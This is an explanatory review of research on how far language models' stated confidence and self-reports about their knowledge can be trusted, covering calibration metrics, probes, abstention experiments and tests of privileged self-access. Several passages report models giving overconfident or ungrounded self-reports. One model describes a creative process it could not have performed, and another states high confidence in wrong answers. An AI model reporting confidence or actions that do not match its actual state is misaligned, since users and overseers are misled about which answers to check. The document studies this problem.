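# How far AI systems' reports about their own knowledge can be trusted

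## What it means for a model to report what it knows

When a large language model answers a question, it can also write something about its answer, such as that it is certain, that it is 90% sure, or that it does not know. Such a statement is a self-report of knowledge. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer. Asked "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B answers "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". In the paper's set-up, the model answers first and then, in response to a second prompt, writes a confidence score from 0 to 99. If the model were to write 90 here, someone who had never heard of Feilden would have a wrong answer and a reason not to check it.

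A confidence score of 90 would not be unusual. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher.

### How a model writes a confidence statement

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a digit. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. This process produces both the model's answer, such as "Architect", and its stated confidence, such as "90".

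Two stages of training shape those probabilities. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters over a very large body of text so that the token that comes next gets a higher probability. The model learns facts at this stage, since knowing someone's occupation helps it predict the words that follow their name. It also learns how people write about being sure or unsure. In post-training, developers adjust the model further with example conversations, human ratings or automatic rewards, until it responds as an assistant instead of just continuing a document. If those rewards favour guessing, they may change the model's reports about its knowledge as well as its answers.

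Developers can also directly train how a model words its confidence. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) describes one method, in which researchers sample a model's answers to a question, estimate how often it answers correctly, and write that estimate into the training example. If the expected accuracy is 0.9, the target text opens with words like "I'm about 90% confident". After such training, the phrase is another output the model has learned to produce in certain contexts, though it may well be accurate there.

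*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a method that shows clearly that a model's stated confidence is generated text. It lets the model's output run up to the characters "0." and then reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for a band of confidence, so a 9 counts as 0.95 and an 8 as 0.85. The sum of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is the expected confidence. If the model puts 60% on 9, 30% on 8 and 10% on 5, the expected confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88, but a reader of the finished text sees only the digit the software picked.

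A model's stated confidence, like the rest of its generated text, depends on the text before it, sometimes in ways unrelated to the answer. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. The three formats would rank the questions in much the same order if they measured one stable quantity, but the rank correlations between them were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet where a model had stated 90 or more, it still passed 26.8% of the time.

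A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Both studies used small and medium-sized open models (up to 7 billion parameters in one and 70 billion in the other), and the effects may be weaker in larger systems.

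### Having an answer, and reporting on it

People tend to conflate four things when they say that a model "knows what it knows": having the answer, having an internal signal about the answer, reporting that signal, and being honest in the report.

For practical purposes, a model has an answer if some way of asking brings it out, though whether this counts as knowledge is a philosophical question. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) test for this in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* by repeating a question that a model got wrong, varying the wording, instructions and settings for picking tokens without adding hints. If any version yields the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion, after people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. If every version yields a committed wrong answer, they call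 the error a confabulation. They treat expressions of uncertainty such as "I don't know" separately and reserve "hallucination" for errors that the model presents with confidence.

If a reworded question about Feilden had produced "politician", the model would have had the answer and failed to give it. A right answer shows that the information was accessible, but after a run of wrong ones, some untried wording might still have worked. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of confabulations as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. Their labels became fairly stable at about ten rewordings.

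While a model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers, called activations, which may carry a signal about how good its answer is before it writes anything about its confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, this information collects at the position just after the answer and travels from there to the position where the model writes its confidence. The signal is distinct from the answer, so a model may lack a fact and still carry a reliable indication that it lacks it, in which case it can correctly say "I don't know".

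A model's statement reports an internal state only if a different state would have led to a different statement. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls this condition grounding and separates it from accuracy. His example is a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model may have learned it in training rather than by inspecting its own architecture. He adds that the state must influence the statement inside the model, so reading back its own earlier output does not count. Confidence reports can also be accurate without being grounded. A model might write "60%" for every question about minor politicians because it usually does badly on such questions, and be right about its odds without using any signal about the particular answer.

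An experiment by Ghosh and colleagues shows how much can be predicted from the question alone. They trained classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether its repeated answers to a question would agree. For factual questions, in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, the classifier at the earliest informative layer did no better than a crude one based only on which words the question contained.

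Whether a report is honest depends on how the statement relates to the signal. A model that writes "90%" can be honest and still wrong if the signal is mistaken. If the signal indicates doubt and the model has learned to write "90%" anyway, the report misrepresents the signal. The statement may also have little to do with any signal about correctness, in which case neither "honest" nor "dishonest" seems the right word. Zhao and colleagues found something close to this in Qwen2.5-3B. They replaced wrong answers such as "architect" with either the truth or another wrong answer of the same type, such as "priest", and measured how strongly the model then leaned towards high confidence scores. Both replacements reduced this leaning by nearly the same amount. They studied only cases in which inserting the truth lowered confidence, so the result describes one kind of overconfidence in a small model,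 and other errors may have different causes.

### Ways of obtaining a confidence

Researchers have five main ways of getting a confidence out of a model.

- Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is.
- Token probability is the probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, usually combined into one score for the whole answer.
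- Agreement among repeated samples is the share of answers with the same meaning when the model answers one question many times.
- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the likely correctness of an answer, from the model's activations.
- Abstention is the model's choice to pass, or to write "I don't know", which observers can treat as a sign of low confidence.

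Some methods ask the model a question but measure a probability instead of reading a written reply. One, called P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". Asking a model whether the answer it has just given is right also differs from asking it beforehand whether it will get the question right. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes the second task as a prediction of the model's own behaviour.

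Each method has practical drawbacks. Scores from token probabilities depend on the rule for combining the tokens, and *I-CALM* (2026) notes that the length and phrasing of an answer can distort them. Most commercial systems do not expose token probabilities, and probes need access to activations, so an ordinary user can only go by the model's own words or ask the question again. Ghosh and colleagues put the cost of sampling repeated answers at about ten times that of a single answer.

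The methods also do not measure the same thing. In that study, stated confidence and the probe scores had a correlation of only 0.09 before any adjustment. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence matched accuracy less well than adjusted token probabilities in all four models it covers. But stated confidence still helped predict when a model would abstain after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, so it apparently held some information that the token probabilities did not. No method is reliable in every setting. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement among samples tracked correctness slightly better than stated confidence or P(True) on 50 hard science questions, which are too few to rank the methods. The researchers could extract a usable stated confidence for only three of 50 competition mathematics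 problems.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right. Under the definition in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026), an answer given with a confidence of 0.8 should have an 80% chance of being right. A model that is right less often than its confidence implies is overconfident, and one that is right more often is underconfident. Current models show both errors, even on the same task. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated an average confidence of 43% when naming the author of a text but was right 5% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude models were underconfident.

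Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a number on the mismatch. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight according to the number of answers in it:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

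A model's accuracy can improve while its calibration gets worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on multiple-choice questions, using token probabilities as the measure of confidence. They found that post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect, by 0.131.

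The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

AUROC measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports values between 0.28 and 0.36 for four model families, which gave higher confidence to their fabrications than to their correct answers.

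Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. Model A states 90% confidence in every answer, Model B states 60% in every answer, and Model C states 95% in its six right answers and 65% in its four wrong ones.

| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 83% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 1 |

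Model A is overconfident by 30 points. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all ten answers the same confidence, so a user can't tell from it which ones to check. Model C is overconfident by 23 points on average, and its ECE of 0.29 is almost as bad as A's. The four wrong answers at 65% contribute 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26, and the six right answers, which should have been at 100% but were at 95%, contribute 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Still, a user who accepts only C's answers above 80% gets six right answers and no wrong ones, which no threshold can achieve for A or B.

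The Brier score reflects both qualities. In a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, the score equals a calibration penalty, minus a term for how well the confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones (resolution), plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are overall. With six right out of ten, the last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. A has a penalty of 0.09 and B has none, and both have zero resolution. C has a penalty of about 0.17, but its resolution is 0.24, the most that these outcomes allow. C's fault is also easier to repair than A's. If the pattern held on new questions, anyone could relabel C's 95% as "right" and its 65% as "wrong", whereas relabelling A's answers can at best turn it into B.

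Real models show the same contrasts. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports nearly identical ECEs for two models on questions about tables: 0.234 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 0.235 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. But GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.522, barely above chance, while Gemini's was 0.812. GPT-4o's Brier score matched its ECE of 0.234, as one would expect from a model that states close to 100% confidence nearly every time, because both measures then roughly equal its share of wrong answers.

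Ghosh and colleagues also found a case like Model B when they compared confidence signals on 842 questions, after rescaling each signal to fit observed accuracy. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples (0.033 against 0.068), but only because it stayed near the average accuracy. Its resolution was half that of sample agreement (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Without a measure of discrimination, readers can therefore infer little from the label "well calibrated" about whether a model's confidence can pick out its errors.

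### Three views, and what depends on them

Researchers hold roughly three views of these reports. The first is that models, for the most part, contain usable information about how reliable their answers are, and that suitable questions elicit it. The second is that models have no special access to themselves, so an outsider with the same question and the same record of past answers could infer everything in their reports. The third is that the reports follow what training rewards, so a model writes "90% sure" or "I don't know" where that kind of text has earned a better score.

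The views call for different precautions. If models largely know what they know, an overseer can collect their reports, correct them for over- or underconfidence, and use them to decide which answers need checking. If models have no special access to their own knowledge, a separate program that predicts their errors from outside would work as well as asking them. If the reports depend on training, test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next, and reports could become less reliable when developers start to reward them.

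Ordinary users mostly do not make such checks. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adopted an assistant's answer on 79% of trials, and on 61% even when the assistant had a record of unhelpful answers. Confidence displays can add to the problem. Interview participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found them useful for deciding when to look further, but at least one took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, though a model can report high confidence without verifying anything.

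Errors matter more when a model does the searching and a person signs the result. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a single-author study from the company Toryx, tested six leading models on questions about a synthetic archive of financial documents. With irrelevant files mixed in, accuracy on the questions that required five linked look-ups ranged from 38% to 71%. In a simpler test on reading charts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but one was right 97% of the time and the other 84%. An analyst who saw only the stated confidence could not have told which model was more accurate. Sánchez concludes that the person who signs should ask for a trace from each claim to its source document, because the signer can check the trace and the model bears none of the consequences of a wrong answer.

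## The view that models largely know what they know

The best-known statement of this view is the title of a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They set out to show that a model can judge its own answers and predict which questions it will get right. They wanted AI systems to be honest, which they thought required a system to recognise what it does and does not know. Their argument starts from calibration. If a model gives calibrated answers to questions like "do you know the answer to X?", they write, it "must know something about what it knows".

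The models tested had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and, except in one quick experiment, were only pretrained. Current systems are far stronger, so the work now matters mainly as history and for its methods, which researchers still use.

The first test used multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The model can answer such a question with a single token, so the probability it assigns to that token can serve as its confidence. On BIG Bench, a large and varied collection of test tasks, the biggest model's probabilities were close to its accuracy. Calibration almost always improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples.

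Kissling and colleagues found the same effect of size in newer open models. The models had to pick the true statement from a set such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". In Google's Gemma 3 family, the calibration error of the raw probabilities fell from 0.395 at 270 million parameters to 0.193 at 12 billion, which is still large. Most of the models were overconfident. Averaging over five rewordings of each statement reduced the 12-billion-parameter model's error to 0.053.

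Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems, because a model only has to compare the listed options. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", the model had to judge whether each remaining option was correct on its own, and both accuracy and calibration dropped sharply. Even the largest model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and more examples in the prompt didn't help.

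### P(True): judging a proposed answer

P(True) is the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether a given answer is true. It avoids this problem because it concerns one answer at a time. The researchers measured it on the models' own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic and school mathematics problems, short programming tasks, and passages with a missing word.

P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples in the prompt, usually lying near 50%, but reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples. The examples improved AUROC much less, which suggests that the model could already tell better answers from worse ones and mainly learned from the examples what probabilities to assign. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this to mean that larger models improve faster at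 checking answers than at producing them.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" reports better results on short-answer tasks when the model is shown five of its own answers before being asked whether one of them is correct. In the paper's example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the five answers include Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each. The prompt then contains some of the useful information, since the model can see which answer keeps coming up.

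The researchers acknowledge that P(True) is weak evidence of self-knowledge in one respect. Whether an answer is true is a question about the world, and the model has no explicit way of telling whether it or someone else wrote the answer. It can rate "George Washington" as true without using any information about itself. The researchers also note that their analysis does not separate the truth from what people say, so a model could give a popular mistake a high P(True).

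### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(IK), short for "the probability that I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly if it samples an answer in the usual way. It comes closer to self-knowledge because it concerns the model's own chance of success and involves no proposed answer.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the model, computed from the activations at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model to produce the right probability at that output. P(IK) is therefore closer to a probe than to a self-report. The researchers also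 tried having the model write a percentage, but dropped the idea after early experiments brought no major gains.

The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions, first after training on trivia alone and then after training on every task except the mathematics problems.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on all but mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
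| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing short programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |
| Missing words | 0.606 | 0.853 |

After training on trivia, the model predicted quite well which trivia and arithmetic questions it would get right. On the other three tasks, its predictions were only slightly better than chance. Its calibration transferred worse, and its predictions on new tasks were mostly too low. On the missing-word task they were consistently low, with a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always predicting 50%. Larger models transferred better than smaller ones.

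P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the training had used questions alone. It was 18% when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Hints towards the solution of a mathematics problem also raised P(IK), while hints from a different problem lowered it. Hints that led to a wrong answer still raised it, but less than good hints did.

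A high P(IK) does not necessarily mean that a model knows the answer in the ordinary sense. Kadavath and colleagues give an example that they credit to the researcher Owain Evans. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random.

### Abstaining without being asked about confidence

Behaviour can also be evidence of self-knowledge. A student who skips mostly the exam questions they would have got wrong shows some grasp of what they know, even if they never describe it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a study from Google DeepMind, tests language models this way in four phases.

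Phase 1 measured confidence before the models could abstain. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba each answered 1,000 four-option factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. As one measure of confidence, the researchers rescaled the probability of the chosen option, using another 1,000 questions to find the adjustment that best matched confidence to accuracy. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked how confident it was on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

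In phase 2, the same questions had a fifth option for abstaining. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its confidence from phase 1 helped predict which ones. A rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

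The researchers compared confidence with three other possible explanations: the difficulty of the question, how easily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text, and the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of them. But the measure of topic and wording kept only 23% of the variation between questions, and a fuller one might have predicted more. They also left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained only 4% of the time, so the finding covers models that make real use of the option to abstain.

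Phase 2 showed a correlation, and phase 3 tested whether the internal signal causes the abstentions. This required access to activations, so the researchers used Gemma. They picked 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with a strong preference for its answer over abstaining and 25 with a weak one. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, then added it to or subtracted it from Gemma's activations while it processed 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of the questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, about 28% with no push, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

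So something in those activations clearly drives abstention, but it is less certain that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how Gemma turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma always chose the option with the highest probability, so a large enough shift towards the real answers reduces abstention by definition. The two groups of questions also differed in how likely Gemma was to abstain, so the direction may partly capture a general readiness to answer.

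The accuracy figures are consistent with this reading. When pushed towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When pushed towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If the larger set includes every question in the smaller one, and Gemma's answers to those stayed the same, it got about 51% of the extra questions right, only eight points below its accuracy on the smaller set.

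In phase 4 the prompt set a minimum confidence for answering, ranging from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, and a model's confidence in phase 1 still predicted which questions it would decline to answer. The models did not follow the thresholds exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it should have abstained only at thresholds above 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma barely reacted to the original prompt, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Whether a model acts on its confidence evidently depends a good deal on how the prompt is worded.

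The study's least favourable result for this view is that Gemma's confidence signal only weakly tracked whether its answers were right, which limits how much using the signal can help. A probe on the activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, and the rescaled token probability reached about 0.62. Any information about correctness that the probe detected beyond the two measures of confidence did not help predict abstention. The activations contained further information about whether Gemma would abstain, but the researchers could not identify it.

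The other models did somewhat better, with AUROCs for token probability between 0.68 and 0.75. The study reports higher figures where it describes the rescaling step, including 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.81 for Gemma, so the exact level is uncertain. Either way, the practical gain was small. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% when it could abstain, and it abstained on more than half of them. If it had been able to identify its wrong answers perfectly, it could have skipped only those and answered the rest correctly.

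### The Delegate Game

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. He distrusts what models write about themselves because they are trained on so much human introspection that they can imitate it convincingly. His method comes from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a trial that seems too hard.

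In his Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of difficult questions to establish a baseline. It then sees the questions again and can either answer each one or pass it to a teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. The prompt includes earlier questions with feedback on the teammate's answers, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. A model that can tell what it knows should answer the questions it got right at baseline and pass the others to the teammate.

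A model could also play fairly well without that ability, by passing on questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for each question's subject, length, share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, difficulty as rated by people. For models that reveal token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

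Many of the 17 models still showed a statistically significant link between being right at baseline and choosing to answer. The link was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3, and few models showed it on all four sets of questions. Newer models tended to do better. Ackerman points out that this measure is severe, because a model can make full use of its confidence and still do badly if that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. When he compared the models' choices with how evenly they had spread probability over the options at baseline, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best case.

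A model may also have a usable signal but set its threshold badly. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the game, found that 8 of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on short factual questions. On the factual questions, GPT-4o delegated too little and two early Claude 3 models too much. A measure that depends less on the threshold showed that most models used some information about their own knowledge on all the question sets, though no score exceeded 0.32. Ackerman found that some models hesitated to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record, which he suspects is a habit from post-training.

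His second experiment tests whether models can predict their own answers. The model sees a baseline question again, without its earlier answer, and is told that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To succeed, it has to work out what it would have answered and avoid that. Some recent models changed their answers more often than they did when told only that the earlier response had been lost, but the effect was modest. The models that did well here were not always the ones that did well at delegating, so predicting one's own answer may be a separate and rarer skill than judging whether one knows the answer.

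### Whether good calibration hides poor discrimination

Critics can object that much of the case for this view rests on calibration, and that even the earlier example model, which stated 60% for every answer, was calibrated. GPT-4o's stated confidence in the abstention study is a real example. Its calibration error was 0.266. When the researchers relabelled each step of the confidence scale with the accuracy they had observed at that step on other questions, the error fell to 0.001, which is almost perfect calibration. But the AUROC stayed at 0.546, so the relabelled confidence was still nearly useless for finding GPT-4o's mistakes.

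The evidence for the view also includes how well models rank questions by whether they can answer them. P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia. A model that gave every question the same probability could not achieve this, and could only choose at random which questions to skip or delegate. In the arithmetic test, the model trained on trivia ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. After training that included arithmetic, its Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.042.

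Kadavath and colleagues' one experiment on post-trained models may be a similar case. Calibration looked very poor at first, but applying the same rescaling to the probabilities in three different tests largely fixed it. They acknowledge that more intensive post-training might do damage that no rescaling can undo.

The objection therefore doesn't refute the view, but the evidence supports a weaker version than the title of the 2022 paper suggests. Models have usable information about whether they are likely to be right. This information distinguished right answers from wrong ones well when researchers trained a model to predict its success on familiar kinds of question, but mostly only modestly without such training.

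### Where the information comes from, and whether it reaches the words

Most of this evidence comes from measures other than what a model would tell a user. P(True) is a token probability, P(IK) comes from an added output, and in the Delegate Game the models only make choices. When the abstention study asked models to state their confidence, the results were worse, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.60 across the four models. A model can thus have information about its chances of being right that it only partly conveys in words. Lindsey tested whether models can report on states he had planted in their activations, and calls that ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

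The source of the information is also uncertain, because a model might predict many of its failures just by recognising questions that nearly every model finds hard. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data and trained each to predict its own success on trivia. They then looked at the questions that only one of the two got right.

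Model A's average predicted chance of answering correctly was 46.3% on questions that only A got right and 40.8% on questions that only B got right. Model B's average was 47.7% on the questions that only B got right and 40.9% on those that only A got right. Each model's predictions therefore contained some information specific to that model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

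In a second test, the researchers trained both models to predict A's successes, and then both to predict B's. If a model has special access to its own knowledge, each should predict its own successes better than the other model does. Model B did, with an AUROC of 0.872 on its own successes against A's 0.846. On A's successes, both models scored 0.863.

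## The view that models have no special access to themselves

Sceptics about self-knowledge in language models would expect mixed results like the last ones from Kadavath and colleagues. They argue that a model can say how sure it is without reading its own state, because it has learned from human text which expressions of doubt go with which kinds of question. It might write "I'm not certain" only because the question looks hard and people are usually unsure about questions like it.

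In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a self-report that seems to come entirely from human habits of speech. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included brainstorming, imagery, revision and reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. A stated confidence of 90% could have the same kind of origin, but it would be harder to dismiss because it can look sensible.

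Sceptics can accept that models' reports about their own knowledge are often accurate. They deny that models have privileged access, meaning information about their own states that an outside observer with the same inputs and behavioural record would lack.

### How to test for privileged access

The usual test compares a model's predictions about itself with those that another model or a simple classifier makes from the same inputs and the same record of the model's past behaviour. If the other predictor does equally well, the model's success gives no reason to think that it used private information.

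Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, build this comparison into a definition. They count a process as introspection if it gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could get it through any process requiring the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because someone with a copy of the model could, with enough work, recover anything in its activations. In their example of a report that fails the definition, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

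### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known evidence for privileged access comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). Models had to answer hypothetical questions about their own output without writing out any reasoning. One question quotes a prompt that asks for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, then asks what the second character of the model's response would be. If the model would have answered "Togo", the correct reply is "o".

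The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on 30,000 examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted the first model's responses on datasets left out of this training. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model overall, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, at 49.4% to 36.6%. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

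In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. On prompts where its behaviour had shifted, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model had apparently not just memorised a description of itself during the earlier training.

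One proposed explanation is that the models succeed by self-simulation: a model internally runs the computation that would produce its answer, then works out the property that the question asks about. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs, such as predicting the main character's name in a story they would write, because a model can't simulate a whole story before producing its next token. The models also lost their advantage in predicting themselves when they had to predict whether they would change an answer after being asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

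Self-simulation helps only partly with reports about knowledge. If Qwen2.5-3B simulated its answer about Henry Feilden, it would arrive at "architect", but this would not show whether the answer is true. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that an answer's correctness, unlike its second character, depends on the world. They think simulation might still help, because it could reproduce the probabilities of the possible answers, and the model could then report an 80% probability as "I'm 80% confident".

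### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model might also predict itself best just because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for this. They studied 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Unlike Binder and colleagues, they did not fine-tune the models.

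One of their two experiments used pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature, such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". The researchers measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences themselves:

Direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure uses prompts that ask which sentence is better English, or whether a sentence is acceptable, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted replies. If a model can introspect on its grammar, its replies should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

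Song and colleagues found no such effect in 294 sentence pairs on which the models did not all agree. A model's replies matched its near-twin's direct preferences about as well as its own, and the match was significantly weaker only for unrelated models. The models were mostly accurate on both measures, so they had understood the question. But the two measures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The other experiment, on predicting the next word, also gave no evidence of privileged access.

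The test may be too strict. If two models have nearly the same internal preferences, a report that perfectly conveyed one model's preferences would also fit the other, so there would be little self-advantage to detect. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) also points out that the conclusion rests on null results. The claim in one version of the abstract that LLMs "cannot introspect" therefore goes further than the experiments support. The experiments do show that asking a model about its grammar is a poor substitute for measuring the probabilities it uses to write.

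Later tests have also had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their responses. When one model was trained to predict the other's behaviour, it did so as well as the other model did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked how often they would behave in certain ways in new situations. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with their actual behaviour, while Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28.

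*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents evidence against this view. Outside predictors forecast a model's behaviour better when they had the model's own explanations of its answers than when they had explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning text that only the explaining model could see, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such text.

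### Predicting one's own correctness

Most of these experiments concern behaviour or grammar. Testing whether a model has special access to its own *knowledge* requires comparing how well it predicts the correctness of its own answers with how well it predicts that of other models' answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports such comparisons with and without fine-tuning, and found that models were not consistently better at predicting their own correctness.

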